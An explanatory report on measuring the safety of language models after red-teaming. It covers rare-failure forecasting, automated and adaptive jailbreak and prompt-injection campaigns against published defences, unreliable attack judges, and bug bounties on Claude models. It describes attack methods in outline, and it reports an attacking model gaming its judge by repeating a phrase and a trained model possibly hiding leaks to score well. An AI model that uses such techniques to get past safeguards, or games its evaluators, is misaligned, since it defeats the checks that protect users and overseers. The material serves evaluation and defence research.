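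Methods for measuring rarer failures still depend on the choice of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, vary them and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that occurs for 1 prompt in 1,000, and the researchers needed as few as 200 tests in all. But their prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a formula, and changing the formula substantially changed the estimates for the same model. They therefore present the results as a controlled way to compare models, not as the rates that users would see.

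### Why a low average doesn't limit an attacker

If 1 prompt in 10 million gets a dangerous answer, a random sample of 100,000 prompts will be clean 99% of the time. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it. More random trials would measure the average failure rate more precisely, but they wouldn't show how hard the prompt is to find.

Even an attacker who guesses blindly can make many attempts. A model with a clean result on AdvBench could still have a failure rate of 0.5%, which is below the 0.57% limit. At that rate, the attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 600 independent attempts.

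Attackers can also do better than guessing by keeping whatever works best. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A tester who used only the original wording could have asked thousands of times without seeing a failure.

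Testers can also search for the worst input, but then they have to count their trials differently. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred. To run a second, somebody has to start again without knowing what happened in the first. Counting every message as an independent trial would make the result look far stronger than it is.

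One such trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Kaur's illustration assumes a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If an unsafe model produces a harm 1 time in 1,000, a single clean campaign is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for that harm.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

The binomial formula uses only passes and failures, so it treats a near miss as a pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict results on a much larger set of prompts. It first estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually pass a single test, but it is closer to failure than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

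They then study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 in 100 have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻³. Looking at prompts ten times as rare cuts the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.25 for the top 1 in 10,000 and about 1.7 for the top 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to have a probability of about 2%, twenty times the figure for the top 1 in 1,000.

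Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the largest values from many distributions follow one of a few standard patterns.

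The same line can be used to forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If 500,000 prompts each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one failure would be 99% likely.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another model to write up to 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or fiftyfold. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average, although many of the probabilities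 were tiny.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but doesn't count other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the worst prompt in the larger set succeeded more than half the time, although none in the small test had. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

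The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, whereas a popular model receives billions of requests. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same source, and that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model's replies.

Later researchers have improved the measurements that go into such forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for individual rare events. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer rather than the chance of one exact sentence. Using 30% of their reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% was another version of one they had already measured.

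*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) put the method of Jones and colleagues to a harder test, using real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

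Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the line fails when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that real use contains. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of including none of them, in which case its highest scores would describe only the ordinary attacks. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues may have been underestimates less often because one set of instructions produced all the prompts for each substance, which probably left fewer unusual kinds to miss.

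A better forecasting formula can't fix this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make their worst failures easier to predict. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Testers should therefore check the model with measurements not used in training.

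## What automated attacks cover and what they miss

If a tool such as PyRIT sends a model hundreds of thousands of prompts without finding a jailbreak, the value of that result depends on how the tool selected the prompts and scored the answers.

### The parts of an automated campaign

An automated campaign starts with a pool of known techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and ways of disguising a request. A program combines these into complete attacks and sends them to the target. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answers. A stopping rule ends the campaign, typically when the program reaches the end of a list or uses up its budget.

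| Part | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Pool of techniques | Any technique that nobody put into the pool |
| Way of combining them | Combinations it never tries, or attacks that need adjusting to this target |
| Target | Weaknesses that appear only in other versions, settings or products |
| Judge | Harmful answers that it scores as safe |
| Stopping rule | Anything that a longer search would have found |

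A fixed campaign chooses all its attacks in advance, while an adaptive one uses the target's answers to choose or improve later attacks. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe an adaptive system that first tries a broad range of risks, then aims more of its attacks at those where it has found failures. It found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every target where they could compare the two. They warn that its failure rates don't show how common failures are in real use, because it seeks out weak spots. Clean results are also affected, because the system has less reason to return to a risk if the first few attacks on it fail, or if the judge wrongly scores them as failed. Readers therefore need to know how many attacks each risk received.

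### 1,500 attacks on four leading models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, launched a public ranking of how well leading models resist jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Their pool has 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They rewrote most of these because developers tend to block widely circulated wordings. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request on their own, and the rest strengthen the attack, disguise it or follow it up with another message.

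These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of them. A program drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

The testers tried the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken over two million prompts, so the testers worked in rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on another 24 requests, and those that succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72. The first round took 240,000 prompts. It probably eliminated few attacks that would have met the 75% threshold,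 since an attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would succeed on at least four of eight about 97% of the time, assuming the judge scored the answers correctly.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
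| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The two lower costs are the amount spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak in a chosen domain, Timm and colleagues estimate a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Those figures exclude biology, where random search found none for any of the four models.

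Grok and Gemini also serve as positive controls, which are systems with a known flaw, used to check that a test can find it. If random attacks worked on Fable 5 as often as they did on Gemini, 1.8% of the time, the chance of all 1,000 failing would have been about one in 80 million. The result is excellent evidence that Fable 5 resists this kind of attack much better than Gemini does.

Random search largely showed where Grok and Gemini were weak, but it understated how weak they were. Random and expert-guided attacks did best in nearly the same domains, yet the expert's attacks were 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert's failure on the other two models is therefore more informative than the failure of random search. If the expert's advantage had been as large there, 500 failed expert-guided attacks would suggest that fewer than about 1 in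 2,000 random attacks would work. But the advantage may be smaller on a well-defended model, where a single filter may block all the techniques that usually work.

### How "none found" becomes $14,000

If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, or 1 in 334, on the share of random attacks that would work. A random attacker would then have to try at least 334 combinations on average. FAR.AI multiplies that number by the cost of testing each combination and gets about $14,200.

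The $14,200 ceiling is a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of the attacks worked, someone trying them at random would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. The ceiling is the same for every model and domain where random search found nothing, including biology for Grok, so it reflects the size of the search rather than how close any model came to breaking.

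A limit of 0.3% also allows for up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. There may be none, but 1,000 random attacks aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

The calculation applies only to someone who picks at random from FAR.AI's pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be especially effective against the best-defended models but cost too much to run on this scale. They also tested only direct chat, so the result doesn't cover products in which a model uses tools. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the testers held some attacks back, and calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", so a model that passes has met a minimum standard. A model that fails is open to attacks that its competitors already stop.

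Other evidence suggests that the top-ranked models can be broken. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic dealt with the problem and released the model again on July 1, about two weeks before FAR.AI tested it.

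*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded in June that even the best-tested models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8. Both findings can be right. A model can give some harmful answers without having a universal jailbreak, and a different attack method may succeed where FAR.AI's fixed combinations failed.

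### What happens when the attacks adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that could adapt to each defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from the reported 2% to 96%.

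The main method for testing prompt injection was an automated search. One language model proposed an injection, the target responded, and another model scored the result from 1 to 10. The first model then used the scores and responses to improve the injection, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table compares this search with a single fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for AI agents.

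| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
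| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting is the marking technique Microsoft uses, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The next four are separate detectors, and MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions across the two runs.

The GPT-5 Mini columns contain eight clean results, including one for a model with no added defence. In all eight cases, the adaptive search succeeded in about half of the scenarios or more. Where it succeeded, it typically needed only about 40 to 110 attempts. Because the clean results were all 0%, they also did not show which defence was best.

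The search seems to have succeeded by fitting familiar disguises, formats and pretexts to the target. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies. A pool of fixed attacks can therefore contain the right idea and still miss the flaw, because the attack needs a few adjustments to work on that target.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some received a detector's confidence score after each attempt, advantages that many real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also left out defences that make an agent fix its plan before it reads any outside text, because in most of the chosen scenarios an injection could not have changed the plan. Those defences suit fewer tasks, but they are another case where ordinary software limits let testers rule out a whole class of attack.

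### Automated search compared with people

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Contestants broke all 29 of the scenarios that the contest shared with the automated search. Since all 29 were breakable, the share that another method failed to break measures how often it misses a flaw. The last column assumes even odds, before testing, that a system is breakable, and that no attack ever breaks a secure one.

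| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Chance that a system is breakable after this attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 0% | 50% |
| Automated search | 69% | 24% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% | 20% |
| All contestants together | 100% | Not measurable |

The contestants' 100% is not an estimate of how often such a crowd finds a flaw, because if a scenario had gone unbroken, nobody would have known whether it was breakable.

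The automated search did nearly as well as the best individual and better than the other two people who attempted every scenario. The crowd's advantage came partly from its size, because many people attempted each scenario, each starting afresh with their own ideas, while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help. If a second run were independent of the first, the chance of missing a flaw would fall from 31% with one run to about 10% with two, but scenarios where one run failed would probably be hard for the next as well.

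People don't always have the advantage. Automated search has since broken safeguards that had survived long periods of human testing.

### Judges that miss harmful answers

All these figures depend on a judge, human or automated, deciding which attacks worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. They gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which came from one kind of attack on two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand.

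| Judge | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Someone using the HarmBench classifier might conclude that Llama 3 was safer, and someone using OpenAI Moderation might conclude the opposite, but the human labels showed little difference. HarmBench missed many answers that contained fake news or fake reviews, and OpenAI Moderation flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Even with a single judge, the success rate can vary widely with the cutoff. When one judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

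The eight judges agreed on most answers but split on most of the harmful ones. They unanimously rejected 918 answers and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as successes. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge will notice the few harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48. If a test had produced only two harmful answers, a judge with that miss rate would have a 19% chance of missing both. The human labels are one person's opinion, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

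*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the effect of such errors:

recorded success rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

FAR.AI's judge had a miss rate of 23.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3% when its staff checked 600 answers. With 60,000 prompts per model in the opening round, a perfectly safe model would have produced about 1,400 false alarms. Requiring jailbreaks to be universal removes nearly all of these. If the errors were independent, a useless attack would have had about a 1 in 55,000 chance of getting the four false alarms it needed to reach the next round.

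The same requirement makes the judge's misses much more serious. By the formula, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record a 75% success rate. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the real successes, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually fail to count as universal. Some of the models' apparent strength in biology could therefore come from the judge missing successful attacks.

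This effect was probably smaller in practice. Attacks that work nearly every time may produce clearer answers, which a judge is less likely to miss. The 600 answers weren't a random sample either, so the error rates may not carry over. The biology safeguards also seem to be real, since the four companies' systems blocked between 81% and 100% of biology requests before the model answered, even without a jailbreak. When FAR.AI's staff read 100 random answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no jailbreaks after a second review. But they didn't publish a similar check for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and finding no jailbreaks in 100 answers is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

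An adaptive attack can also learn to fool the judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. For this reason, they checked their successful attacks by hand. Such checks make harmless answers with high scores fairly easy to catch, but harmful answers with low scores are harder to catch because nobody reads most of the apparent failures in a large campaign.

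### How the instructions steer the search

People still have to tell an automated attacker what to look for. To see how much the wording matters, Feffer and colleagues adapted the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises to three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. A language model followed these 45 sets of instructions in 22,500 simulated attacks on five openly available models.

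Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. These differences may not be due to the examples and definitions themselves, because the templates that included them also differed in other ways. The evidence on the level of detail is stronger, because Feffer and colleagues varied it themselves.

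Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the attacker was told broadly to look for physical harm. They succeeded 5.3% of the time when it was told to look for one specific and very dangerous harm, probably because the model guards against that harm more closely. If attacks were independent, 20 in a row would fail about 5% of the time under the broad instructions and 34% of the time under the specific ones. Changing only the instructions could therefore make a clean result about seven times as likely. Some of the successes under the broad instructions may have been milder harms, however, so the two clean results wouldn't support the same claim.

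Feffer and colleagues want reports to disclose the instructions, or to describe them if publishing the full text would be dangerous. Their practical advice is encouraging because rewriting the instructions takes almost no work compared with running a larger campaign.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

People who fuzz software also have to decide when to stop. If a program has survived a million random inputs, they want to know how likely the next one is to do something new. In *STADS* (2018), the software researcher Marcel Böhme borrowed a method from the study of wildlife. An ecologist who has caught many species only once can expect to find more, while one who keeps catching the same species has probably seen most of those that the traps can catch. The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number:

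chance that the next catch is a new species ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Here *n* is the number of catches and *f*₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. This works because any of the catches could have come last, and the last catch would have been a new species only if no other catch belonged to that species. That is true of *f*₁ of the *n* catches.

In fuzzing, a species can be a path, which is the particular set of program parts that an input runs. Suppose testers try a million random inputs, and 50 paths occur only once. The chance that the next input follows a new path is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If testers also count each kind of crash as a species, the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash is no higher than this.

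If a million purely random inputs cause no crashes, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 3 in a million on the chance of a crash. But it treats all inputs that don't crash the program alike. The Good-Turing estimate uses the variety among those inputs to show whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program.

Testers of language models would find such an estimate very useful, but they have less to count. They could sort Grok's 63 random jailbreaks into kinds and count the kinds that occurred only once. For Fable 5 there were no jailbreaks to sort, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind would be 0/1,000, which is far too confident. Testers would need some sign of how varied the failed attacks were, such as which safeguard stopped each one.

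The estimate is also too low when attacks share a source. Suppose 1,000 random attacks reveal four kinds of jailbreak that occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is about 0.4%. If the program had sent every attack in two almost identical wordings, each of the four would probably have appeared twice, and the estimate would have fallen to zero although the testers had learned almost nothing more. Even with no duplicates, the estimate applies only to the next attack from the same pool, so testers who have exhausted 67 techniques can't use it to predict what a 68th would find.

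Adaptive attacks cause a different problem, because the chance of success changes as the search builds on earlier results. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make further inputs from it, so a flaw that was almost impossible to reach at the start may become easy to reach later. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and colleagues, 2021) reports that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk in such a search. An engineer who relied on them might have to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they indicated.

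Nasr and colleagues saw a similar change when they attacked Data Sentinel, a defence that uses a hidden key to detect injected instructions. The attacking model first tried simple prompts, which all scored badly. Later in its training, it found a few that got partly past the defence and quickly refined them into an attack that worked. If the testers had stopped just before it found those prompts, they would have had a long record of failures and no sign that the defence was about to break.

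## What hours of human testing without a break show

AI companies often describe human red-teaming in hours. A company may report that outside testers spent 1,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. That is a lot of testing, but the public can easily spend more time trying to break a popular model in the days after its release.

### An unfinished waiting time

Testers in such an exercise stop before they find a first break, so they don't know how long finding one would have taken. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know those patients survived for at least a certain time, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call a waiting time censored when they know only its minimum.

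The simplest model assumes that breaks come at a constant average rate of *r* per hour:

chance of no break in *T* hours = e⁻ʳᵀ

The chance of seeing no break in *T* hours is 5% when the rate of breaks per hour, *r*, is about 3/*T*. This is the rule of three again, with hours in place of prompts. After 1,000 clean hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.003 breaks per hour, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, if 10,000 members of the public each tried for an hour one evening, they would find 30 breaks on average.

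Thirty breaks is a pessimistic limit, and the two "neutral" starting points mentioned earlier give forecasts of ten and five. But even a much stronger system will probably break. If the true rate is one break every 5,000 hours, the system has an 82% chance of passing the 1,000-hour test and an 86% chance of breaking at least once in 10,000 hours of public attempts.

### Why the rate changes

The number of testers can matter more than the number of hours they work, because testers differ in how much they can find in an hour. Suppose that only one person in 500 could find a universal jailbreak, and that this person would need about 20 hours. A bounty with 100 participants would have an 82% chance of including nobody who could find one, and it would then end clean whether the participants worked for ten hours each or a thousand. If 50,000 people tried after the release, about 100 of them would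 be able to find one.

Testers also learn, so the rate may stay near zero for days and then rise, much as it did in the automated attack on Data Sentinel. It can also fall, because a team that has tried all its ideas may learn little from another 1,000 hours. A public release brings in people with different ideas.

Attackers can also share what works. One person may post a partial success that somebody else completes, and a finished jailbreak takes minutes to copy. Anthropic planned for this in a May 2025 update on its bug bounties, which said it would accept reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums.

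Assuming a constant rate is therefore a poor way to predict how many breaks will follow a release. It is more useful for checking whether a later break contradicts a clean test.

### The Constitutional Classifiers trials

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters that check what users send to a model and what the model writes back. Anthropic trained the filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. It then held two trials in which it invited people to break them.

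| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in one week |
| System | Prototype | Updated version |
| Task | Get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | Get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Largest prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

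Anthropic reported that "no universal jailbreak was discovered" during the bounty. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to be practical. The updated version refused only slightly more harmless requests than an unguarded model and needed 23.7% more computing power. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the updated version and 86% of the time against an unguarded model. Anthropic concluded that the updated version was about as robust as the prototype.

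The demo of the updated version ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025. It had eight levels, each with one question, and nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of an answer and make substantial changes for some questions. The other two got answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal.

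Chance could explain the difference between the two results, even if the updated version was no weaker than the prototype and the bounty was well run. If both systems had a true rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty would still find none 44% of the time. Counting people instead of hours gives a similar answer. If one person in 339 could find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would have a 58% chance of including nobody who could.

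The timing of the four successes is harder to reconcile with a constant rate. If each day had been equally likely to produce a success, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 1 in 150. A rate can rise during a test for ordinary reasons. Here, effort may have increased after the third day, when Anthropic announced cash prizes, and participants needed time to work through the levels. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it would have had another clean result, from perhaps 2,600 hours of work.

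The successful attackers used familiar techniques, such as role-play, encodings and harmless substitutes for suspicious words. The 10,000 artificial prompts had included many of the most effective known attacks, so the attackers' advantage probably came from adapting those techniques to this system.

Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept setting them off and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. However, the grader wrongly refused to score about 1% of submissions, and 10% for the fourth question. A grading error could have hidden a success if Anthropic hadn't checked. It estimates that running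 the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all results, and it re-marked the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

### What the 1,000 hours for Claude Fable 5 covered

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially offered only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including classifiers that detect requests related to cyberattacks and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that an outside bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing".

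Most of those hours came from the public part of the bounty. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, participants in that part attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. The Opus 4.8 setup used the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different version of the probe, a component that screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. By June 5 participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes represents "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". That averages about 36 seconds per attempt.

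A private competition tested Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions. At 36 seconds each, they would add up to only 20 hours, and 20 clean hours are consistent with one break every seven hours. The private testers may have spent much longer on each submission, but Anthropic doesn't give a figure. Participants in the bounty also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic lists all these limits in the system card, but the launch post gives only the total.

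Other outside testers worked on the safeguards too. One was the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation set up in 2023.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | No universal jailbreak, one for a Firefox exploit and others for simpler tasks |
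| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, partial success on longer tasks |

The institute's jailbreak got answers to individual questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a cyberattack, but they could not get it to complete long tasks reliably. They were still working when Anthropic released the model.

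Another partner tried single harmful questions with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The institute's experts needed only hours to get past the safeguards, which someone who read only the partner's result would have thought very strong against single questions.

There is good evidence that the safeguards were much better than earlier ones. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Its automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of them and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. The older models served as positive controls for the automated attacker. Anthropic reports no similar check on the bounty's participants, so readers can't tell how many of them could have broken a weaker system.

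### Three claims of a break

At least three separate claims of breaking Fable 5 appeared within a week of its release, and they are easy to confuse.

The first came from a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after the launch, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get information from the model about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It accepted that Pliny had got the model past some refusals, but said the separate classifiers had kept working.

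The second claim led to the suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

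The third claim came from 0DIN, a group that tests AI models against a collection of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 of them had worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. The drop from 91 to 11 is evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were better than Opus 4.8's, even though Hall presents the 11 successes as a warning.

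Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access to routine defensive work but not to any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

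If this is right, the outputs in the report gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get. But the safeguards failed to block something Anthropic had set them to block. Anthropic had deliberately included many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the Amazon technique got past the safeguards within that margin. The comparison with weaker models also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, not how much further somebody could have taken the technique.

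Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in the report, so it is weaker evidence about variations an attacker might try next.

### Does a narrow jailbreak contradict the clean result?

A narrow jailbreak doesn't contradict a report that testers found no universal one. The launch post's claim was about universal jailbreaks, and the system card had already described jailbreaks for single tasks. On June 30 Anthropic still reported that "no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 have been discovered at the time of writing". It classed the jailbreaks reported so far as minor, meaning they reached only into the safety margin.

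There is a practical reason to treat a universal jailbreak differently from one that works on only a single request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If an attack had 50 steps and each needed a new jailbreak that took two hours to find, the attacker would spend 100 hours finding jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak would remove almost all of that work.

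The clean result depends heavily on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. Anthropic's system card defines it as a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. The UK institute's early jailbreak worked on single questions in several areas of cybersecurity, so someone concerned mainly with dangerous information might have counted it as universal. The launch post avoids this difficulty by specifying that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak for "long-form agentic tasks", long jobs that a model carries out with tools.

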